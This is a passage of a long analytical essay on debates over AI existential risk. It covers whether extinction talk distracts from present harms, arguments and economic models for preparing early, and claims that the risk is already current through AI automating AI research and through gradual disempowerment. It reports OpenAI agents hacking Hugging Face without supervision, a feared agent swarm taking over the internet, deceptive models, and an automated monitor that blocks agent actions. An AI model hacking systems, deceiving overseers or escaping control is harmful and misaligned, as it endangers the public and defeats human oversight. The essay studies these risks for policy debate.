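The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both of them. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success led to the investment, which then increased the alarm. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy discussions, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. AI companies also talk about present harms. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

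Their evidence on politicians is more convincing. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Fear of extinction did not dominate the state's AI policy. Still, the legislature spent time debating and passing the bill he vetoed, and it could have used that time for something else.

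On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, because interest in one danger from AI can lead people to notice others, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they too have an institutional interest in the question.

A critic can also defend the distraction argument without claiming all four effects. Richards and colleagues need only the premise that attention is finite. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about which problems matter. Vivid stories may make this worse. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make AGI easy to discuss,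 which does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

If attention is finite, worrying about extinction does take attention from something else, which might be discrimination by algorithms but might equally be tax reform. Richards and colleagues add that attention to extinction can impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. This seems to contradict their premise that attention is finite, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry would hold only if work on present harms also reduced the existential risk, as they believe it does.

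### Three experiments on worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts about AI, one on its threat to humanity's existence, one on its immediate harms, and one on its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

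Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Not every study used all three ratings. Hoes and Gilardi split the capability question after the first study because they realised it might mix likelihood with impact.

Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the estimated changes. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

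| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Estimated change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

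Only the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms fits the distraction argument, and it was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold. It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement. That study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, which is compatible with a small fall but hard to reconcile with one as large as 0.42. In all groups, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

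The results justify a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Participants, who came from a paid survey panel in two rich countries, saw five headlines in an online survey, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. They also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they had human extinction in mind and suggests that the impact scale is a crude measure. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

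### Money and lawmakers' time

A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but budgets and parliamentary time are limited. If a legislative committee has time for only one AI bill this year and chooses one on catastrophic risk, a bill on biased algorithms is displaced. A survey of voters would miss this because they may be just as concerned about bias as before. Hoes and Gilardi also studied the general public, not the small group of officials, grantmakers and researchers who make such choices.

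Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on what such people did largely from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about extinction. He checked whether the surge of interest in extinction that spring had reduced interest in present harms. People searched Google for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations at least as often afterwards as before. In a simple statistical model, most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright fell somewhat as interest in extinction rose, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by a similar amount.

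Grunewald found no sign of a funding collapse either. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League both received large foundation grants in 2023, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, covered bias, fraud and job losses.

However, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald, like Swoboda and colleagues, thinks this is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit focuses on warming and leaves local air pollution to national governments. That is plausible, but ministers still spent most of those sessions on one set of concerns. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called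 apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out catastrophe.

Grunewald calls each strand of his evidence weak. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 figures could reflect earlier priorities. A search trend cannot show what people would have looked up if nobody had warned of extinction. The examples in Swoboda and colleagues stop in 2024. They make it unlikely that talk of extinction had caused a large loss of money or political attention by then, but they could miss a smaller or later loss.

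### Whether the talk serves the companies

Some critics accuse AI companies of deliberately diverting attention. Hanna and Bender describe the laboratories' warnings as "posturing" and the voluntary commitments that executives made to Biden in the summer of 2023 as "toothless". *Nature*'s editors compare the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argue that portraying AI as all-powerful attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation.

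Jecker and colleagues argue that people who profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about its ethics. Their argument does not require bad faith, because they say such a conflict can bias people's judgement without their noticing. In their shorter *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they propose starting any ethical criticism of AI with the concentration of power in large technology companies. Richards and colleagues, who share the worry about distraction, think most researchers who warn of extinction are sincere.

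Commercial interest is a poor guide to which side people take. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted attention to stay on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the argument against making extinction a global priority, is a vice president at Google. Many signatories of the Statement were academics with no company to promote.

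Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be risky for a company because it invites regulation. But the risk depends on the kind of regulation. A licensing requirement for the most powerful models might suit a large company that could afford to comply and wanted fewer rivals, and it would not cover hiring software.

A warning may be true even if a company gains from it. The conflict of interest is still a good reason to look for independent evidence and to keep companies from writing their own rules. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) calls for this in the form of government regulation based on people's rights.

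### Where the two concerns meet and where they compete

Many proposals would serve both sides. Gebru and her co-authors at DAIR want the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies accountable for what their products do. Someone who fears losing control of AI has reason to support this too, because a regulator cannot judge how dangerous a model is without knowing how its developer built it. Richards and colleagues favour research on detecting manipulation by AI, which would help against today's fraudsters and might later help against deceptive AI systems. They also expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should have no part in the nuclear chain of command.

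Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that tackling current problems could help prevent extinction. VentureBeat reported that the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had already taken the view that neglected present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

Concern about present harms and concern about extinction sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. Someone concerned with present harms might put this first, while someone concerned with extinction might consider it ineffective. Richards and colleagues worry that if researchers had to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, they might spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

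The conflict is greatest over the open release of models, which lets anyone download and run them. A government that fears an AI spreading beyond human control has reason to restrict open release, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But Richards and colleagues warn that restrictions could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Outside researchers would find it harder to examine the models for bias, and the companies whose power Gebru and Jecker want to limit would have fewer competitors.

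## The view that preparation must start before the danger exists

A government that restricts the open release of AI systems for fear of losing control of them is acting against a danger that, on the best evidence, no existing system poses. People who favour early preparation think such action can be reasonable, though they disagree about which measures are worth taking. By preparation they mean research, training, new institutions, law and emergency planning, but not necessarily slowing AI down.

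Their argument has four premises:

1. AI able to cause an existential catastrophe may arrive within decades, or sooner.
2. Some of the safeguards against it take years to build.
3. The first failure could be irreversible, so nobody can count on learning from it.
4. Preparing costs little beside what people could lose.

If all four premises are true, some work should start before the danger exists. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can accept all four. But the argument fails if any premise is false. If people could build every safeguard in a week, or repair the damage from a first failure, they could sensibly wait. The fourth premise also limits the conclusion to measures whose burdens are small relative to the risk they remove, so the argument may justify a research grant but not a moratorium.

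### Russell's principle

*Human Compatible* combines the first two premises in Russell's reply to Ng that when to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Russell estimated that superintelligence was about eighty years away, which he called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate, and said that it still required several major breakthroughs. He still wanted to start early because the task was so large. Researchers would have to switch from building machines that pursue fixed objectives to building machines that learn what people want.

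By September 2026, OpenAI's technology had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, without human supervision. That month Russell still placed the existential danger in the future. He told the news agency AFP, whose report Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*, that existential fears do not concern current AI systems. He thought the higher risk over the next year or two was people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack. He nevertheless wanted governments to license AI, as they do aviation and medicine. These statements are consistent because he believes action is due before the dangerous system exists.

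Hanson's objection concerns the fourth premise. Russell's book approvingly quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that sceptics and believers alike want a few bright people to start on preliminary work. Hanson pointed out that the book asks for much more, since replacing the standard way of building AI would be hugely expensive. He is right that these are different requests. Russell can defend the preliminary work by its low cost, but to defend the redesign he has to show that it would remove enough risk to be worth the money.

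### A memo in 2050

Robert Wiblin defended the second premise in 2015 in *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He imagined a memo arriving in 2050 with the news that someone would invent smarter-than-human AI within five years.

Wiblin took the case for waiting seriously. By 2050 people would know better what form the technology was taking, how to make it less risky and whom they had to persuade. He accepted that an hour of work probably becomes more valuable as the critical moment approaches, and that people in the 1920s could have done little directly about nuclear weapons policy. But he listed several things that take decades and that nobody could put together after the memo came:

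- expertise in security policy;
- the credibility, contacts and concrete proposals needed to change policy quickly;
- researchers good enough to influence the direction of the technology;
- better international relations and stronger controls on the spread of weapons;
- better forecasting and decision-making in governments, intelligence agencies and armed forces;
- organisations that do all this well, and funders who understand them.

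He asserted that these things take decades but did not measure how long any of them had taken in the past. The claim is most plausible for experience and trust. A ministry can hire a hundred people in a year, but it cannot give them twenty years of experience in five, and a government cannot rush its rivals into trusting it. Researchers at RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* programme on AGI likewise conclude that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

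Wiblin's view is closer to Hanson's than it first appears. Hanson wrote in his review of Russell's book that when a danger is still vague, people should usually collect general resources and wait until they know more. Most of Wiblin's list consists of such resources, and most of them do not depend on knowing how AGI will work. But Hanson has mainly emphasised invested money, and money won't be enough to hire experienced people in 2050 if nobody trained them in 2030.

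### How low a probability is enough

Price replies to *Nature* that worse dangers need attention at lower probabilities, which he sums up in the slogan "Big bang, low bar". He connects this point with the third premise. People learn to manage familiar dangers from past accidents, and write the lessons into checklists for cockpits and operating theatres. New dangers have no such record, so people must rely on expert judgement, including judgement they would prefer not to hear.

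His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven crew members died in January 1986. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

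Price takes a benchmark for AI from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He suggests one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the human species that people should accept.

Price's limit is hard to apply because he does not say what period it covers, and a flight lasts a few hours while the development of AI will last for years. Russell uses an annual limit. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, while some AI companies speak of a 10–20% risk of extinction and some of their engineers of 60–70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His own figures imply a factor of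 one to seven million, or less if the companies' estimates cover many years, but the gap is still enormous.

A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. That is easily enough to justify paying experts to study the danger, but not to justify rebuilding an industry. Price's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the burden of proof. Emergency departments treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack cases, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts guard more carefully against convicting the innocent than against acquitting the guilty. Price likewise thinks that anyone who wants to set aside the risk from AI needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it.

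### Acting now or waiting to learn more

Investigating a danger takes time, and people have to decide whether to act before they have finished. Economists have studied such decisions since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined irreversible choices.

Suppose a landowner is deciding whether to build on a wild valley. Building would destroy the valley, but if she waits, she may learn that people value it more than she thought, and she can still build later if they do not. Waiting therefore has a value, called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves this value out, so a planner who relies on one will build too readily.

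Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered the opposite case, in which doing nothing causes the irreversible harm. Consider a town that discharges sewage into a lake. If the town stops and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can start again, but if it continues past some critical point, the trout may never return. Here the prospect of learning more favours early action. In both cases the better choice, other things being equal, is the one that leaves people able to use what they learn.

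The town cannot recover what it spends on a treatment plant, however, and this may be a reason to wait. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows that the irreversible cost of a policy favours waiting, while irreversible harm favours acting early. In its example, a policy against pollution costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, which would ordinarily justify adopting it today. But in ten years society will learn whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and at $10 the policy is not worth its cost. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion and causes $1.24 billion of extra damage, so it is slightly better than acting now. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and society should act at once.

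His next result shows that greater uncertainty about a harm is not always a reason to act sooner. When he widens the possible damage to between $0 and $40 a ton while keeping the average the same, waiting becomes the better choice again, even for the longer-lasting pollution. This is because the chance of discovering that the policy was unnecessary has become more valuable.

Extinction differs from Pindyck's pollution because nobody would be left to use the information. What people learn by waiting is useful only if it comes early enough for them to finish a safeguard. A simple calculation shows what this implies. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and suppose that people who wait will find out. Let h be the chance, if it is real, that the catastrophe comes before a safeguard begun later is ready. If the safeguard costs C, works when it is ready in time, and would prevent a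 loss L, starting now is better when

p × h × L > (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected loss from starting late, and the right side is the expected saving if the danger is imaginary. With p and h both at 10%, starting now is better if the loss is more than 90 times the cost. If the safeguard had only a 1% chance of working, the loss would have to be more than 9,000 times the cost. For a $10 billion research programme, that is $90 trillion, less than the world economy produces in a year. The loss from extinction would easily exceed that. A long halt to AI development could cost far more than $10 billion, so the same calculation might not favour one.

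Both versions of the economic argument apply to AGI. Launching a superintelligence resembles building on the valley because it might be irreversible, so delaying the launch has value if people can learn something useful in the meantime. Neglecting safeguards resembles polluting the lake. Safety research has a further advantage that neither example captures. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, but people will learn much of what they need to know about AGI only if someone does the research.

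### Preparing for anything

The comparison with Pascal's wager raises the wider objection that, if very small probabilities are enough, the argument seems to justify preparing for anything someone can imagine. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Prothom Alo. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", though he too wanted governments to regulate AI. Price answers that people always face new risks with rough and disputed numbers, and that doing nothing is also a choice based on them. This is a good reply to someone who wants to wait for better statistics, but it does not show that Hubinger's figure is about right.

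The other premises do more to limit which dangers the argument applies to. An alien invasion might be irreversible too, but nobody knows of any process leading to one or can name a safeguard that would probably help. Companies are openly trying to build AGI, and Wiblin can list things that people would need if they succeeded. Even then, work on AI risk has to compete for money with work on pandemics and nuclear war, and a project is harder to justify if it is unlikely to succeed, just as it is if the danger is unlikely.

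The objection is weakest against what RAND calls "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Better forecasting in government would help with wars and epidemics. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would help against human criminals even if no AI ever escaped control. Someone can support these measures while thinking an AI takeover almost impossible. But RAND also asks which safeguards could constrain a superintelligent system, and the case for working on that question depends on how probable the danger is, because the work would be largely wasted if nobody built such a system.

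That probability need not be high in the near future. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but she wanted people to work on vulnerabilities now because otherwise it would be too late.

### The people who die while others wait

Delaying AI as a precaution can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an AI that could prevent these deaths would save more lives the sooner it came. Bostrom (2026) builds a model around this loss of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

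The model includes only the interests of people now alive. In its simplest version, they must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, they will live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of disaster, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when the risk is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

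A second version lets people choose when to launch. Safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. They should wait until another year of safety work would save less expected life than the delay would cost. Bostrom's formula gives these optimal delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
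|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a slow or moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it improves very fast, a short wait gains most of the benefit. The risk can still be high at launch. If it falls by 10% a year, people should launch once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

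Bostrom also finds that aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the delay, while giving priority to the worst off generally shortens it. His distinction between the time before AGI exists and the time after matters more for preparation. He expects safety work to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, when researchers can examine the real system. On that assumption, the best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

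The burst of progress is an assumption, and it helps only if people can keep the system under control while they study it. Counting only people now alive also makes a large difference. Bostrom acknowledges that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. He leaves future generations to later work, though many living people care whether humanity survives after they die. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk.

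### Preparation that delays nothing

The harm Bostrom attributes to delay comes only from measures that postpone the benefits of AI. A moratorium postpones them directly, and he adds that export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder would probably slow AI a little too, whatever their purpose. By his reasoning, people would die if the licensing that Russell wants held back a safe system. Russell would reply that accidents cause delay too. Between 1991 and 2010, for example, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

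Training experts, improving government forecasts and studying how to control AI need not delay AGI. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay before launch is 9.4 years. If earlier research had cut the starting risk to 20%, the best delay would be eight months. If it had instead made the risk fall by 50% a year, the best delay would be 3.9 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3% instead of 19%. Someone who wants the benefits of superintelligence soon therefore has good reason to fund safety research early.

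The final pause would need preparation too. A company with a lead over its rivals could pause alone, but Bostrom thinks any such lead is now only a few months. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, he suggests, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Diplomats could work on these problems for years before a pause without delaying AI. Engineers could also develop safety tests in advance, although Bostrom points out that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

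## The view that the risk is already here

Anyone who prepares for a danger assumes that it has yet to arrive. Some people think this assumption is out of date for AI, and they give different reasons:

- AI already does much of the work of building more capable AI, so the process leading to the danger has begun.
- AI systems now in use do damage that could add up to an existential catastrophe.
- AGI exists, or comes so close to existing that the difference hardly matters.

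Each reason uses "current" in its own sense, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### AI that helps to build AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks recursive self-improvement has begun. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

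Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

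Amodei does not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers the models extremely useful for such research, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It is level AL4 on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI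 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. More than 90% of the work at Anthropic was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Using Claude to rate Claude's own contribution is an obvious weakness. The index also measures Claude's share of tasks rather than its share of progress. If Claude leads mostly routine work while people choose the direction, the quarter of tasks it leads may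 account for much less than a quarter of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

The figures on supervision may be more relevant to control. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

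Outsiders have little other evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect automation in real research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the useful evidence comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

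METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reported in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

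This is better evidence than the 26%, because it concerns the speed of progress and comes from outside the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautioned that its index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

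### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines such an acceleration as progress that AI alone can keep accelerating, without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design better ones, though I.J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

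Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Raising a model's score by one point through better algorithms requires an increase of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same computing power does the work of 15% more.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so another 15% of efficiency at the same pace takes about 15% more research effort.
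3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by at least 15%.

If the better model adds that much effort, the company gains the next point at least as quickly without adding people or chips. If it adds less, each further point takes longer unless the company adds more of either.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity gain from AI has increased by about 9% for each point that models' scores have risen. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An increase of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

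Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Its best guess, made with low confidence, is that AI had sped up Anthropic staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. Over the same 16 points, that would be a speedup of less than 3% per point.

But the figure is probably rising. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled between those two models, the increase would reach 15% per point as long as the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. However, these numbers came from informal polls on Slack. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling what each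 person gets done does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' "not yet" is reasonable for September 2026, but it is a rough estimate and could soon be out of date.

An acceleration might also stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half. Or progress might speed up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but stay slow elsewhere. METR looked for significant bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of them.

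### Current or only foreseeable

Suppose workers are filling a reservoir behind a dam that has a crack near the top. The water is still too low to flood the town below. The flood lies in the future, but the residents could also call the danger current, because the water will reach the crack unless somebody stops the work. If the builders had drawn up plans but not started work, the danger would only be foreseeable.

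AI development is more like a dam whose reservoir is filling than one that exists only as plans, since companies have hired the staff, bought the chips and handed part of the research to AI. But nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about whether there is a danger at all. Someone who expects people to keep control of AI however capable it becomes can accept every figure about Claude without accepting that there is a danger. The evidence on AI research shows that a process is under way and speeding up. Anyone who calls the risk current on that basis must also believe that the process leads to danger.

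If Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI progress still depends on companies adding researchers and chips, and would slow if they stopped. That is limited comfort, because they are not stopping. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, and companies could build a dangerous system by continuing to add researchers and chips, without any self-sustaining loop. A loop would mainly shorten the time available for safeguards.

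Amodei puts the worst dangers in the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He would have no reason to propose such limits if he thought full self-improvement had already happened. His essays are best read as a claim that action is needed now, before the dangerous system exists.

### Harms that add up

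Some people think the danger comes from many smaller harms that have already started. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this idea accumulative risk. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A decisive risk, by contrast, is the chance of one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

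In the kind of case she describes, convincing AI-made fakes first lead people to distrust the news and their governments. Automation then disrupts the economy, while millions of poorly secured devices give attackers new ways into essential systems. When a cyberattack brings down several power grids, officials tell people where to find food and how to stay safe, but many no longer believe them. Unrest spreads, governments blame one another, and the collapse becomes irreversible. The harms are worse together than separately because each one leaves people less able to cope with the next.

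Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several paths from existing AI to existential risk, and one begins with rivalry between states. In 2017 China published a plan for AI as part of its effort to become a technological superpower. An American national commission later warned that the country's technological lead, the basis of its economic and military power, was under threat. If both countries conclude that they are in a race, they have reason to cooperate less, skimp on safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. That makes war between them more likely, and a great-power war could push one side into using nuclear or biological weapons. This could happen even if the AI is not very capable and gives neither side an advantage, because the belief that it will give one is enough to start a race.

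Every step is plausible, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think some of these trends have begun. But a chain of five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the end. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also largely set aside how AI could reduce existential risk, so their account cannot establish whether existing AI increases existential risk overall.

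Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. For governments, the argument goes like this:

1. A government today needs its citizens to earn the wages it taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, and companies and ministries that refuse to use it fall behind.
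3. The government comes to rely on AI-run businesses for revenue and on automated forces for security.
4. Citizens can no longer put pressure on it by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight.
5. The government has less reason to look after them, and they have no means of forcing it to.
6. People permanently lose control over their future, and perhaps the resources they need to stay alive.

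In this account, no AI has to rebel, and each decision to use AI can look sensible to the person who makes it. Some oil states show a milder version of the same mechanism, since a government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxpayers. In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, one of the paper's co-authors expects that either gradual disempowerment or a sudden takeover could end in extinction, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not.

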